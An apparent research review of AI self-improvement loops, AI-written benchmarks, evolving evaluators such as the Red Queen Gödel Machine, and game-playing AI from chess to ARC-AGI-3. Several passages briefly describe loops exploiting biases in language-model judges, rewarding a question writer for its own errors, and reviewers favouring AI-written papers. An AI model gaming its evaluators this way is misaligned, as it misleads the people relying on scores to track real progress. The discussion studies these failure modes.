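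Adding conditions to a task is another way to make it harder. *BenchAgents* (Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2024) used four agents built on GPT-4o to plan a benchmark, generate its tasks, check them and write the grading code. One of its benchmarks covered meeting scheduling, where an earlier test had saturated. Most problems in the earlier test involved two people and a single day. The new one added people, days and constraints, and all seven models in the study did worse as the constraints increased. A short program can confirm that at least one time slot meets every constraint, so the question writer doesn't have to be good at scheduling.

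No such program exists for their other benchmark, where the task was to write long texts that met a list of requirements. A language model had to judge whether each task was possible, and it rejected 27% of them, sometimes because two requirements contradicted each other. On a sample of 50 tasks, it agreed with human checkers only 76% of the time.

Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, compared several models as question writers. Automatic checks removed about 11% of the nearly 17,000 questions as broken, with rates from 3.5% for GPT-5 mini to 14.1% for a Qwen model. Models that wrote more broken questions also tended to write questions that separated strong models from weak ones less well. Skill at answering questions correlated only moderately with skill at writing them (0.37), and this figure is rough because at most eight models did both.

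Broken questions are especially harmful if a loop rewards the question writer whenever the system being tested fails. Many of the apparent failures could come from wrong answer keys, as with questions that people collect by searching for failures. The loop would then reward the writer for its own mistakes.

Software tasks are easier to check because a computer can run them. *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) describes agents that build software benchmarks from a written description. The agents built 198 of a planned 200 tasks, such as repairing programs and reproducing reported faults, at an average of 36 minutes and $0.79 each. At that price, a benchmark the size of SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) would cost about $395. *Embodied-BenchClaw* (2026) describes a similar system for building tests of spatial reasoning.

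Bouzenia and Pradel warn that a task can run and still be invalid. Having a person check each task for half an hour, at the $47 an hour implied by the estimate for GDPval's reviews, would cost about 30 times as much as building it.

### Problems that models set themselves

An AI system can train on problems it sets itself. One part, the challenger, writes problems, and another, the solver, attempts them. The system then trains on the problems the solver gets right some of the time.

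The systems differ in where the answers come from. According to *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), Absolute Zero sets itself coding problems and checks the answers by running Python. SPICE bases its problems and answers on a large collection of documents. R-Zero has no outside source, so the model makes up both the questions and the answers. The paper's own system, R-Few, keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the challenger some human-written examples.

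These methods produce gains, at least for a few rounds. *MM-Zero* (2026) reports that a model trained on visual problems it had generated itself went from 50.7% to 54.1% on visual maths benchmarks in three rounds. Average accuracy was still rising after five rounds, which are too few to show where it would level off. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applied the approach to agents that search for information. Both challenger and solver improved substantially in the first round, but after the second, the results depended on the size of the model. *Dr. Zero* concludes that technical constraints prevent this kind of self-improvement from continuing indefinitely.

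*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes a method in which a model learns from some problems with known answers and then labels further problems with its own answers. Over three rounds of training, its answers became more accurate even as it moved on to harder problems. The model supplied only the answers, so the result may not carry over to systems that also write the questions.

The model's answers also became more consistent across repeated attempts, but consistent answers can still be wrong. Suppose a problem has two plausible answers, and the model makes nine attempts and treats the more common answer as correct. The majority will be right about 73% of the time if each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 27% of the time if each has a 40% chance. Training on the majority answer makes the model more consistent in both cases, but in the second it usually learns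 the wrong answer. Checking answers with Python or against some known answers would show whether the model was learning the right ones.

### Can an AI agent build a whole test?

A loop also needs tests that are cheap enough to run on every new version. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *EvalResearchBench*, asked whether AI agents could build such tests. They gave each of nine agents three hours, $100 for its own computing and $100 for trying out questions on models. Each agent had to submit at least 100 questions, new or reused, on coding, office work and reasoning, with programs to grade the answers.

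The study then ran the finished tests on 13 models and compared the results with the models' published scores on 14 established benchmarks, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. While building its test, an agent could see scores from only six of those benchmarks and experiment on only four of the models.

The study measures ordering by pairwise agreement. For each pair of models that an established benchmark separates, the new test earns one point if it puts them in the same order and half a point if it gives them the same score. A test that gave every model the same score would therefore get 50%. The best possible result was 91%, because the established benchmarks sometimes order the same pair differently.

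A second measure also takes the size of the scores into account. If x is a model's score on the new test and y its score on the established benchmark, the measure is

100 × 2Cov(x, y) / (Var(x) + Var(y) + (x̄ − ȳ)²),

where x̄ and ȳ are the average scores. It gives 100 for an exact match. A test that ranked the models perfectly but scored every one of them 20 points too high would get only 33 if the models' scores had a standard deviation of 10 points.

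For comparison, the researchers chose 16 public sources of questions, decided how many to take from each, and drew 120 at random. Twelve of the 13 models completed this sample, so the table includes only those 12.

| Who built the test | Pairwise agreement | Score match |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 76.1% | 22.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.2% | 17.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.1% | 21.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.5% | 20.5 |
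| Random sample | 68.3% | 13.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 65.0% | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.8% | 20.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.5% | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.6% | 17.1 |

With all 13 models included, Grok's test ordered about 75% of pairs correctly, about 60% of the way from chance to the 91% limit. Only four of the eight agents in the table beat the random sample on ordering, two of them by less than a point. Seven of the eight beat it on matching scores. The ninth agent, Claude Fable 5, built a test that ran out of money before it scored every model. Each agent had only one try, so a second run could change their order.

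The agents did some sensible quality control. GPT-6 Astra noticed that answers to one of its questions lost marks for omitting a statistic the question hadn't asked for, and rewrote the question. But serious faults remained in some of the finished tests. One of DeepSeek's questions asked for a letter count and also supplied the answer. In nearly half the attempts at Astra's spreadsheet tasks, the model hit the length limit before giving a final answer. Those tasks still improved the ordering considerably, perhaps partly because some models were better at finishing within the limit.

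Grok's test was also the cheapest to run, at $8.63 for all 13 models. Fable 5.1's test had about the same number of questions and cost $109.41. Scoring GPT-6 Astra on Grok's test cost $3.58. At that price, a loop could score 80 versions of an agent for about $286. In the Darwin Gödel Machine study, scoring one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost $350.

Three of the strongest models scored 100% on Grok's office-work questions. A self-improvement loop built on any of these models could not use those questions to detect further improvement. Grok had assigned 94% of the weight to six of the 20 questions, mainly to reproduce the scores available to it.

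The study measures how well agents can reproduce what existing benchmarks show, which is a different skill from inventing a harder target. A cheaper copy of a benchmark would let a self-improvement loop test more versions for the same money. But once the leading models tie on the original, the copy has no ranking to reproduce. And if an agent invented a good test of an ability that none of the 14 benchmarks covered, the test might get a low score because it could rank the models differently.

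### An evaluator that improves along with the agent

Many benchmarks are graded with answer keys or software tests, but research papers and written proofs often need a language model as the judge. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) cites evidence that the order and length of answers can sway such judges, and that the judges may favour their own work. It recommends checking for these biases in each scientific setting. A self-improvement loop that searches for high scores is likely to exploit these biases.

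The Red Queen Gödel Machine, built by Iacob and colleagues, tries to improve the judge as well as the agent. In the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*, an announcement of the work, lead author Alex Iacob calls a fixed test a ceiling that a self-improving agent can't get past. The difficulty with changing the test is that the loop may no longer be able to tell whether the agent is improving. The system's solution is to change evaluators only at set points:

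1. During one stretch of the search, called an epoch, the same evaluator scores all the agents that need one.
2. Meanwhile, the search produces new evaluators and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers.
3. At the end of the epoch, a new evaluator takes over only if it does better on the anchor.
4. After a change, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It re-scores old agents only when the search returns to them.

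To be cautious, the third step compares evaluators by a low estimate of their likely accuracy instead of their raw accuracy. The estimate is lower when there is less evidence. For example, an evaluator that was right on 9 of 10 examples would get about 64%, while one that was right on 80 of 100 would get about 73% and win despite its lower raw accuracy.

Erasing the old scores was important because when the researchers kept them, a new evaluator barely changed the ranking of agents. Re-scoring costs money, so the opportunities to change the evaluator get further apart as the search goes on. If each gap is twice as long as the last, a search with 1,000 evaluations requires at most 2,000 repeat evaluations.

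The October 2026 version of the paper compares this system with a similar search whose evaluators never change. On DeepSWE, the software tests still scored the coding agent, and an evolving code reviewer provided a second score. The resulting agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, against 75.0% for the agent from the fixed search. All the reported DeepSWE percentages are consistent with 112 graded attempts per agent. If so, the standard error of the difference is about 5.5 points, and the 7.1-point gap could easily be luck. The evolving system also scored higher on Polyglot, 71.7% to 69.9%, and used fewer tokens.

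Improving two roles at once took less extra work than it might seem, because most edits helped both. In the DeepSWE run, 83% of the accepted edits changed code that the coder and the reviewer shared.

The gains were larger for writing research papers, where no benchmark can score the result directly. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers from the best evolved writer and 21.8% of those from the fixed search. One of the four reviewers came from the evolving system, but without it the averages would still be 43.7% and 25.7%. The writer got better at satisfying AI reviewers, including some it had not trained against, but no human expert read the papers, so it is unclear whether the research also improved.

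The results for proof writing were weaker. The evolved prover averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 3.73 for the fixed search and 4.07 for a hand-designed system. The standard error of each average was about 0.4. The hand-designed system earned full marks more often, on 55.0% of problems compared with 48.3% for the evolved prover. The evolved prover's lead in average score disappears when the evolving system's own grader is removed from the panel.

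In a July blog post, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues acknowledged that the wins in proof writing were narrow and appeared only in longer searches, and that their runs had been short. They expected the benefits to build up as agents face a series of stricter evaluators, but had not yet tested that at scale.

Another experiment changed the tasks instead of the evaluator, which makes it a small test of a succession of benchmarks. The agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot, and the search scored them on how well the robot walked. The walking task stayed the same in one version, while in the other the researchers put a progressively larger obstacle in the robot's path.

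In the held-out test, the same agents had to write reward functions that taught the robot to jump. Agents from all five searches with the growing obstacle succeeded, compared with three of the five with the fixed task. The average score was also 19% higher with the growing obstacle. Five searches of each kind is a small sample, but the result supports the idea that raising the difficulty can produce more transferable skills than a fixed target.

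### What a fixed anchor can't measure

Iacob and colleagues admit that the anchor limits how good the evaluators can become. A good anchor keeps an evaluator accurate, but the evaluator's score doesn't rise if it notices something the anchor's examples don't test. Suppose the anchor for a code reviewer contains 200 labelled changes, and the current reviewer judges them all correctly. A new reviewer might do the same and also catch a kind of security flaw that appears in none of the 200. The two would tie on the anchor, and the system keeps the old reviewer in a tie.

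The paper also proves that the replacements must eventually stop. If the system compares evaluators exactly on an anchor of N equally weighted examples, each new evaluator must get at least one more example right than the last, so there can be at most N replacements. The anchor is itself a fixed benchmark that tests evaluators instead of agents, and it can saturate too.

This still gives the loop more room than a fixed evaluator would, and the anchor may last a long time if its examples are hard to judge. But hard examples often have unreliable labels. The anchor for paper reviewing consists of past accept-or-reject decisions, which Iacob and colleagues call imperfect. An evaluator that matched them perfectly would also reproduce the human reviewers' mistakes.

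One way past the limit is to reward evaluators for something the anchor doesn't cover. The reviewer from the fixed search accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. To correct this, the researchers collected AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted, then rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. Half of a reviewer's score came from recognising good papers in the anchor, a quarter from recognising bad ones in it, and a quarter from rejecting the collected papers. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates and still agreed with the anchor 80% of the time.

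This corrected a known bias, but people had to judge which way the reviewers were wrong. The new reward counts rejection as the correct decision for every collected paper, regardless of quality. If the AI writers began writing better papers than people do, the loop would still reward reviewers for rejecting those papers. The researchers would have to notice this and change the reward, because the anchor contains no examples of such papers.

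### Deciding what is worth testing

Li and colleagues' system is the clearest example of people setting the limits while AI writes all the questions. It could only use topics that counted as important, which for most subjects meant topics whose Wikipedia articles had at least 500,000 views. For maths, people removed unimportant topics by hand. Human raters later judged the questions about as important as those in MMLU, so an AI system can follow a standard of importance set by people.

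People made similar choices in the other projects. Butt and colleagues started from a description of the ability they wanted to test, and Zheng and colleagues started from four existing benchmarks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose the 14 benchmarks that their agents had to imitate.

An automatic measure of a new benchmark's worth would be hard to design. EvalResearchBench rewards a test for ranking models as existing benchmarks do, which discourages new ideas. AutoBencher instead gives a test credit for novelty when its ranking differs from the one existing benchmarks predict. But a test with many errors in its answer key could also produce an unusual ranking. Both measures use only the models' scores, which can't show whether a surprising result comes from a new ability or a bad question.

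A loop could instead test a proposed benchmark by improving an agent on it and then checking whether the agent had also become better at another task, as the robot experiment did with walking and jumping. AI systems could do this without human help, but each test would require a full run of the loop. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's cost of $22,000 per run, testing ten proposed benchmarks would cost about $220,000. Someone would also have to choose the other task, and an agent that had already mastered it could not show an improvement.

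## Game challenges from chess to StarCraft

People have been choosing targets for AI systems since the 1950s, and for most of that time the most famous ones were games. Games are convenient targets because the rules determine who won and human champions provide a standard. As programs mastered one game, researchers turned to others that seemed harder. This history is the longest record of what a succession of human-chosen targets produces, although people improved the programs, rather than a self-improvement loop.

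### Deep search and the fast fruit flies

In 1965, the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod defended spending expensive computer time on chess by calling the game the drosophila of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) examines how well the comparison holds. AI's founders thought a machine would have to reason much as people do to play chess. The Computer History Museum traces this belief to a philosophical tradition that valued logic above social and bodily skills, so the founders' choice of chess partly reflected their idea of intelligence.

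Claude Shannon described two approaches to programming chess in 1950. A "Type-A" program examines nearly every line of play to a certain depth, while a "Type-B" program follows only the promising ones, as people do. Shannon preferred Type B but explained only Type A in detail. Type A uses a rule called minimax. Suppose one move could leave the program a rook ahead or a pawn behind, depending on the opponent's reply, and another could leave it a pawn ahead or level. Under minimax, the program scores each move as if the opponent will choose the most damaging reply, so it plays the second move.

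Minimax was easy to program and played better on faster computers. After a minimax program won the main computer championship in the early 1970s, researchers almost completely abandoned Type-B programs. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with 480 custom chips that together evaluated 200 million positions per second.

Ensmenger argues that this work on computer chess taught researchers little about human thought or about solving other problems. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, complained that it was as if geneticists had bred racing drosophila and ended up with "very fast fruit flies". Unlike researchers working on language, chess researchers had tournament results that showed regular, visible progress, which helped them keep their standing when funding was scarce.

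Chess therefore met two of the conditions in the argument for successive benchmarks. It provided a usable target for decades, since there was always a slightly stronger opponent, and programs kept improving. But this progress did not transfer to other problems. Ensmenger blames this less on chess than on how minimax had shaped work on it, and a much more general method later succeeded at chess.

### What each later game was supposed to add

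One reply to Ensmenger is that people noticed the problem and chose later games partly to correct it. When he wrote, the best Go programs were only as good as advanced amateurs. Minimax worked so badly on Go that some researchers hoped the game would force them to find more general methods. The table lists the main challenges by the date of the best-known result.

| Game | Difficulty it added | System | What worked |
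|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | Dice | TD-Gammon, 1992 | A neural network trained by self-play |
| Chess | Long lines of play | Deep Blue, 1997 | Very fast minimax search |
| Go | About 250 moves per turn, and positions that are hard to evaluate | AlphaGo, 2016 | Neural networks guiding a selective search |
| Poker | Hidden cards | Libratus, 2017 | Self-play to find a strategy that is hard to exploit |
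| StarCraft II | Real-time play on a partly hidden map | AlphaStar, 2019 | Imitation of people, then a league of opponents |
| Dota 2 | Teams of five and long games | OpenAI Five, 2019 | Self-play on a very large scale |
| Atari | Raw images, and one method for many games | Agent57, 2020 | Reinforcement learning with varied exploration |

The table also shows that progress didn't follow the order of the challenges. TD-Gammon, built by Gerald Tesauro at IBM, learned backgammon by playing against itself five years before Deep Blue's win, but similar attempts at chess in the 1990s produced much weaker players. Backgammon's dice lead a self-playing program into varied positions, whereas a chess program can keep playing the same narrow kind of game. Self-play became the leading method only after researchers had much larger neural networks, of a kind developed mainly for recognising images. A researcher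 who worked only on the listed games would have had to wait for others to develop those networks.

In chess, a move's value depends only on the position, but in poker it also depends on what the player does with other cards. If a player bets heavily only with strong hands, opponents soon learn to fold. The poker program Libratus therefore used counterfactual regret minimisation. In this method, the program plays itself and records, for each decision, how much better each alternative would have done, which is called its regret. It then chooses alternatives with high regret more often. In a two-player game, its average strategy approaches one that no opponent can beat in the long run.

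The Atari benchmark was the most direct attempt to make generality the target. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) describes software that connects AI agents to hundreds of old video games, each different and designed to challenge people. Because game companies had already made the games, researchers got a varied set of targets with little work of their own. They still had to agree on how to score agents, and Machado, Bellemare and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) that evaluation methods had become very diverse.

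*Agent57* (2020) reports the first system to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari set, but the system needed 90 billion frames of practice per game, or about 47 years of play at 60 frames a second. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) compares Agent57 with a later agent, MEME. In Alien, MEME scored 84,000 after a billion frames, while Agent57 scored about 3,100 after a billion and 253,000 after 90 billion. In Bowling, MEME scored 262 after 200 million frames (39 days of play), more than Agent57's final 240.

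The Atari games became a useful target again once researchers began to measure how quickly an agent learned them instead of how well it eventually played. The new target used the same games, but someone still had to decide that learning speed mattered.

### The method moved to new games, but the players did not

AlphaGo learned first from records of human games and then from self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used self-play alone. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, generalised the method into AlphaZero, which they applied to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It starts from random play and repeats four steps:

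1. A neural network looks at a position and gives each move a probability, p, and the position an expected result, v.
2. A search uses these estimates to explore promising lines, and produces its own, usually better, move probabilities, π.
3. The program plays both sides of a game using the search, and records the result, z, as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

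l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖².

The first term gets smaller as the network predicts game results better, and the second gets smaller as its move probabilities get closer to the search's. The last term penalizes large values of the network's parameters, θ. Because the search usually chooses better moves than the network alone, it keeps giving the network a target slightly beyond its current ability, as the reach premise requires.

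AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training and Elmo, a leading shogi program, after less than two. It used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the training games. In 100-game matches, the fully trained players won 28 and drew 72 against Stockfish, and won 90, drew two and lost eight against Elmo. In Go, AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. It examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it was much closer to Shannon's Type-B program than Deep Blue had been.

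*Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program could be both general and strong. But the generality was in the method. Silver and colleagues used the same network design and almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, then trained a separate network from scratch for each game, so what the chess network learned did not help with shogi.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes MuZero, which keeps AlphaZero's style of search but learns its own model of how a game responds to moves. AlphaZero needed the rules to look ahead, but an Atari screen doesn't supply them. MuZero set a new record for average performance on Atari and, like AlphaZero, was superhuman at chess, shogi and Go. It still did badly on a few Atari games where rewards are rare, such as Montezuma's Revenge, and it too trained separately for each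 game.

A trained network often handled only part of a game. AlphaStar used a separate network for each of StarCraft's three playable races. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2 in a version limited to 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

A trained player can become part of another system, but this doesn't make its skill general. In Queen, a chess system from Princeton, a network from the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero reads the board and a small language model puts the network's output into words. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) gives Queen a chess rating of 2697. Without the chess network, the language model's rating was 514, and it lost all 32 of its games.

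A self-improvement loop's prospects therefore depend on which improvements it keeps when the target changes. If it improves only a network's skill at one game, it may have to start again with the next. If it improves the way it learns, as researchers did between AlphaGo and MuZero, it can use the improvement elsewhere. The Darwin Gödel Machine's better file-editing tools are closer to the second kind of improvement, though they are useful mainly for programming.

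### Self-play finds the opponents, but people chose the games

Self-play solves the supply problem inside a game. On the Elo scale, the standard rating system in chess, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A game against a fixed opponent saturates like an ordinary benchmark. A player 800 Elo points ahead has an expected score of 99.0%, and gaining another 50 points would add only about a quarter of a percentage point. Self-play avoids this because each improved version of the player becomes an opponent that can be used to measure the next improvement. After gaining 50 points, a player has an expected score of 57% against its earlier version, whether it is a beginner or a champion.

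In AlphaGo Zero, a newly trained network replaced the previous best only if it won at least 55% of games between them, which corresponds to a gain of about 35 Elo points. AlphaZero dropped this test and always generated games with its latest network. This worked well in chess, shogi and Go, so a self-improvement loop doesn't always need to score each version before building on it. But AlphaZero still trained on the result of every game, and the rules guaranteed that those results were correct.

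Self-play can still stop providing new challenges. Many experts believe that perfect play in chess leads to a draw. If so, two nearly perfect players would draw almost every game, even if one of them had improved a lot. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws already compress the rating scale at the top level. Go leaves top players more room to improve, but it too has perfect strategies that can't be improved.

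Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies without improving, as Leibo and colleagues warned. AlphaStar's designers had to anticipate this problem and build a league of agents to prevent it. The league included older versions of the agents, as well as some agents trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. By late 2019, the main agents ranked above 99.8% of human players.

Self-play at Go would never have moved AlphaZero on to StarCraft. POET generated new obstacle courses for its walkers, but self-play gave game-playing systems like AlphaZero only new opponents. People chose each new game, for mixed reasons. Chess had centuries of prestige and a ready-made rating system. Later, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin offered $100,000 for a program that could beat the world champion, and Ensmenger thinks the prize narrowed researchers' attention further.

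The history of games supports combining benchmarks with open-endedness. Once people had chosen a game and its rules, a program could generate a long series of challenges without further help. But people still had to recognise when they were no longer learning much from a game, and find another that exposed something current methods couldn't do.

### How much of this reached language models?

Much of the training method carried over to language models. OpenAI first tested PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind OpenAI Five, on Atari games and simulated robots in 2017, and later used it to train language models on human ratings. Learning from such ratings also had an early success on Atari, where researchers had people compare short clips of an agent's play and trained the agent to do what they preferred.

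Noam Brown, who built Libratus with Tuomas Sandholm, found that letting a poker program search ahead before it acted improved its play far more than extra training did. Brown later worked on OpenAI's o1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof drew on game research more directly in 2024, combining a language model with AlphaZero's algorithm to search for mathematical proofs.

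But the knowledge that makes language models useful came from text, and the Transformer came out of research on translation. Some methods from games also didn't carry over to language models. While developing R1, DeepSeek's researchers tried a search like AlphaZero's but abandoned it. Text offers far more possible continuations than a board game, and they couldn't train a model to evaluate unfinished answers reliably.

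Games therefore supplied some important parts, but alone they would probably not have led to language models. It is also hard to know how much depended on games. PPO might have emerged from the robot tasks alone, and researchers could have discovered the value of longer reasoning from maths problems. The record fits better with a broad set of targets, worked on by people who share methods, than with a single series that gets steadily harder.

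### New games for current models

Games are again being used to compare general models. Google and the data-science site Kaggle launched Game Arena in 2025, starting with chess. OpenAI's o3 won the opening exhibition, beating Grok by four games to none in the final, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains that the official ranking instead uses over a hundred games between every pair of models.

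In February 2026, Game Arena added poker and Werewolf, a conversation game in which some players secretly work against the rest. Kelly (2026) writes in Google DeepMind's announcement, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, that the games were added because real decisions rarely come with perfect information, which was also researchers' reason for moving on from chess. At the time, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash were the top two models at both chess and Werewolf.

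Kelly also points out that a game gets harder as the competitors improve. This avoids a fixed ceiling, but a rating only compares models with one another. If every model is bad at spotting a liar, the best of them can still rank first at Werewolf. A self-improvement loop would also need some games against outside opponents, because a version that beats its predecessors may just have learned their weaknesses.

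ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions, tests something closer to what the Atari researchers wanted, because the player has to learn each game while playing it. Its makers set up an in-house game studio. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the main requirements:

- At least two of ten members of the public must finish the game on their first encounter with it.
- Random play must complete a level less than once in 10,000 tries.
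- The game must differ from existing video games and from the studio's other games.

The designers checked the last requirement by asking whether one program could solve two of their games and be less than half as long as the two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. As with Epoch AI's maths problems, thinking of new games was often harder than building them.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% on July 9 and 30.16% on July 24, less than six weeks before GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score. The scaffold also mattered for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the gain to keeping the model's earlier reasoning and condensing long histories. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the best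 score with the simpler standard scaffold was still only 81.2% in December, by Claude Fable 5.2.

Even so, this is a large change from the older game programs. AlphaZero trained on about 2.9 billion sampled positions for each game. GPT-6 Astra played the ARC-AGI-3 games with its parameters already fixed, and ARC Prize found that it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. A smaller system can also do much of this. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for an agent built on an open model. The agent learned each game by testing guesses about the rules and saving the results in files, without training on the test games.

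A trained system can now apply its skill to a game it has never seen, at least when the game is small and turn-based. But developers may have trained their models on many similar games, which would make the new ones more familiar than they look. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with the two earlier ARC-AGI tests. When Gemini 3 worked on a puzzle from one of those tests, its reasoning used the benchmark's numbering of the colours, which the prompt hadn't mentioned.

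Hand-written scaffolding transferred much less well. A scaffold that researchers had designed around a few of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. A self-improvement loop that edits its own scaffold could also end up with one that transfers poorly if it practised on too few games.

Some further progress also doesn't show up in the scores. Each level's score is the square of the ratio between the human baseline's action count and the model's, so a model that takes twice as many actions gets 25%. Extra credit for beating people is capped, and a game's total can't exceed 100%. GPT-6 Astra already used about half as many actions as the baseline on average. A loop could keep trying to reduce the number of actions, as the Atari researchers did with practice time, but each level requires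 some minimum number.

The foundation decided instead to build another test. Faisal reports that it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, four to seven months after models mastered ARC-AGI-3 in their best setup. People are still choosing what the next game should add, and this time they have chosen tasks that will require a system to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

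## Whether climbing benchmarks builds general ability

A succession of benchmarks can sustain a self-improvement loop only if gains on one benchmark help with the next. Game researchers reused their methods from one game to the next, but each trained player could play only its own game. In current systems, gains might transfer through a better scaffold, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, or through reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself.

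### Transfer between coding benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested the best agent from each of their two runs on the benchmark that run had not used. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent and 30.7% for the agent evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent and 50.0% for the SWE-bench agent.

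About 90% of the possible gain carried over from SWE-bench to Polyglot, but only about 15% carried over in the other direction. The smaller gain could be luck, because the standard error of the difference is about 4 points if the researchers used 200 tasks, as they did in a related test.

Differences between the tasks may explain the asymmetry. A Polyglot exercise mostly involves writing a solution in one file, while a SWE-bench problem may need edits to several. Tools for working on a large codebase also help with small exercises, but an agent that practises on small exercises has less reason to develop them. If this is right, a self-improvement loop would develop more that it can reuse when its benchmarks are demanding and varied, but one run on each of two benchmarks is weak evidence.

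The improvements also held when the model was changed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the system acquired general skills, but all these tests involve programming, where a better file editor helps with almost every task.

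Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested the assumption behind the loop, that agents with higher coding scores also make better edits to themselves. Using finished searches, they compared the scores used to choose parents with the best score that each agent's descendants later reached. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was between 0.29 and 0.41, depending on the benchmark and on how they weighted the agents. An agent's score therefore accounted for at most about a sixth of the variation in its descendants' best scores.

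Their own system rates an agent by the share of tasks that it and all its descendants have solved. If an agent solved 20 of 60 tasks and its three children together solved 100 of 180, its rating would be 50% instead of 33%. This kind of rating predicted descendants' success better, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.87. The same benchmark can therefore guide a loop better if agents are rated partly on their descendants' results.

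Wang and colleagues also ran a longer search on all of SWE-bench Verified, which raised the agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 similar tasks that the search had not used, its score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. About two thirds of the gain carried over, although a 5.3-point difference on 207 tasks could be due to chance.

### Learning how to improve

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a loop could learn to improve agents in one field and then use what it had learned in another. Each program in their system has a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that edits the whole program, including itself. They first ran the loop on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and on writing reward functions for a simulated robot.

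They then moved programs from those runs to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and gave each program 50 steps to produce a better grader. The meta agent could not change during those steps, so the test measured what it had already learned. They also moved each part of the program separately to find out which one mattered.

| Part taken from the earlier runs | Median gain in grading accuracy |
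|---|---|
| Neither | 0 points |
| Task agent | 10 points |
| Meta agent | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. During the earlier runs, it had started to track scores across versions and keep notes on what had gone wrong, which is useful for any task. For example, it noted that a change had made the paper reviewer accept 94% of papers, and the next edit corrected for this.

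The 62-point gain is less impressive than it sounds, because the starting agent scored zero only because it didn't give its answers in the required format. Fixing the format could have produced a large jump without any improvement in mathematical judgment. The advantage from earlier practice also shrank with time. When the researchers let the whole program change over a 200-step run, programs from the earlier runs reached 64% and programs that started from scratch reached 61%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier practice clearly gave the loop a head start, but there is little evidence that it raised the level the loop could eventually reach.

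The tasks in another study are closer to the work of improving AI. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe AIDE², a system built by the company Weco AI. It has two loops:

1. An outer agent proposes a rewrite of a research agent's code.
2. The research agent works on a set of tasks, such as training a model or improving the software around another AI agent. It can see a public score for each solution it tries.
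3. The system grades its final solutions on private data. The rewrite becomes the new starting point only if the average grade beats the best so far.

Every version gets the same amount of money for each task, so a rewrite can't score higher by spending more. In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the average grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own research agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749.

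The researchers then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the search. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four. Three covered the same kinds of work as the original tasks, but the fourth involved improving the numerical core of a weather-forecasting model. On this task, the final agent and an earlier version from the same search found the same kind of improvement in all three attempts. The starting agent and the human-built agent each found a comparable one at most once.

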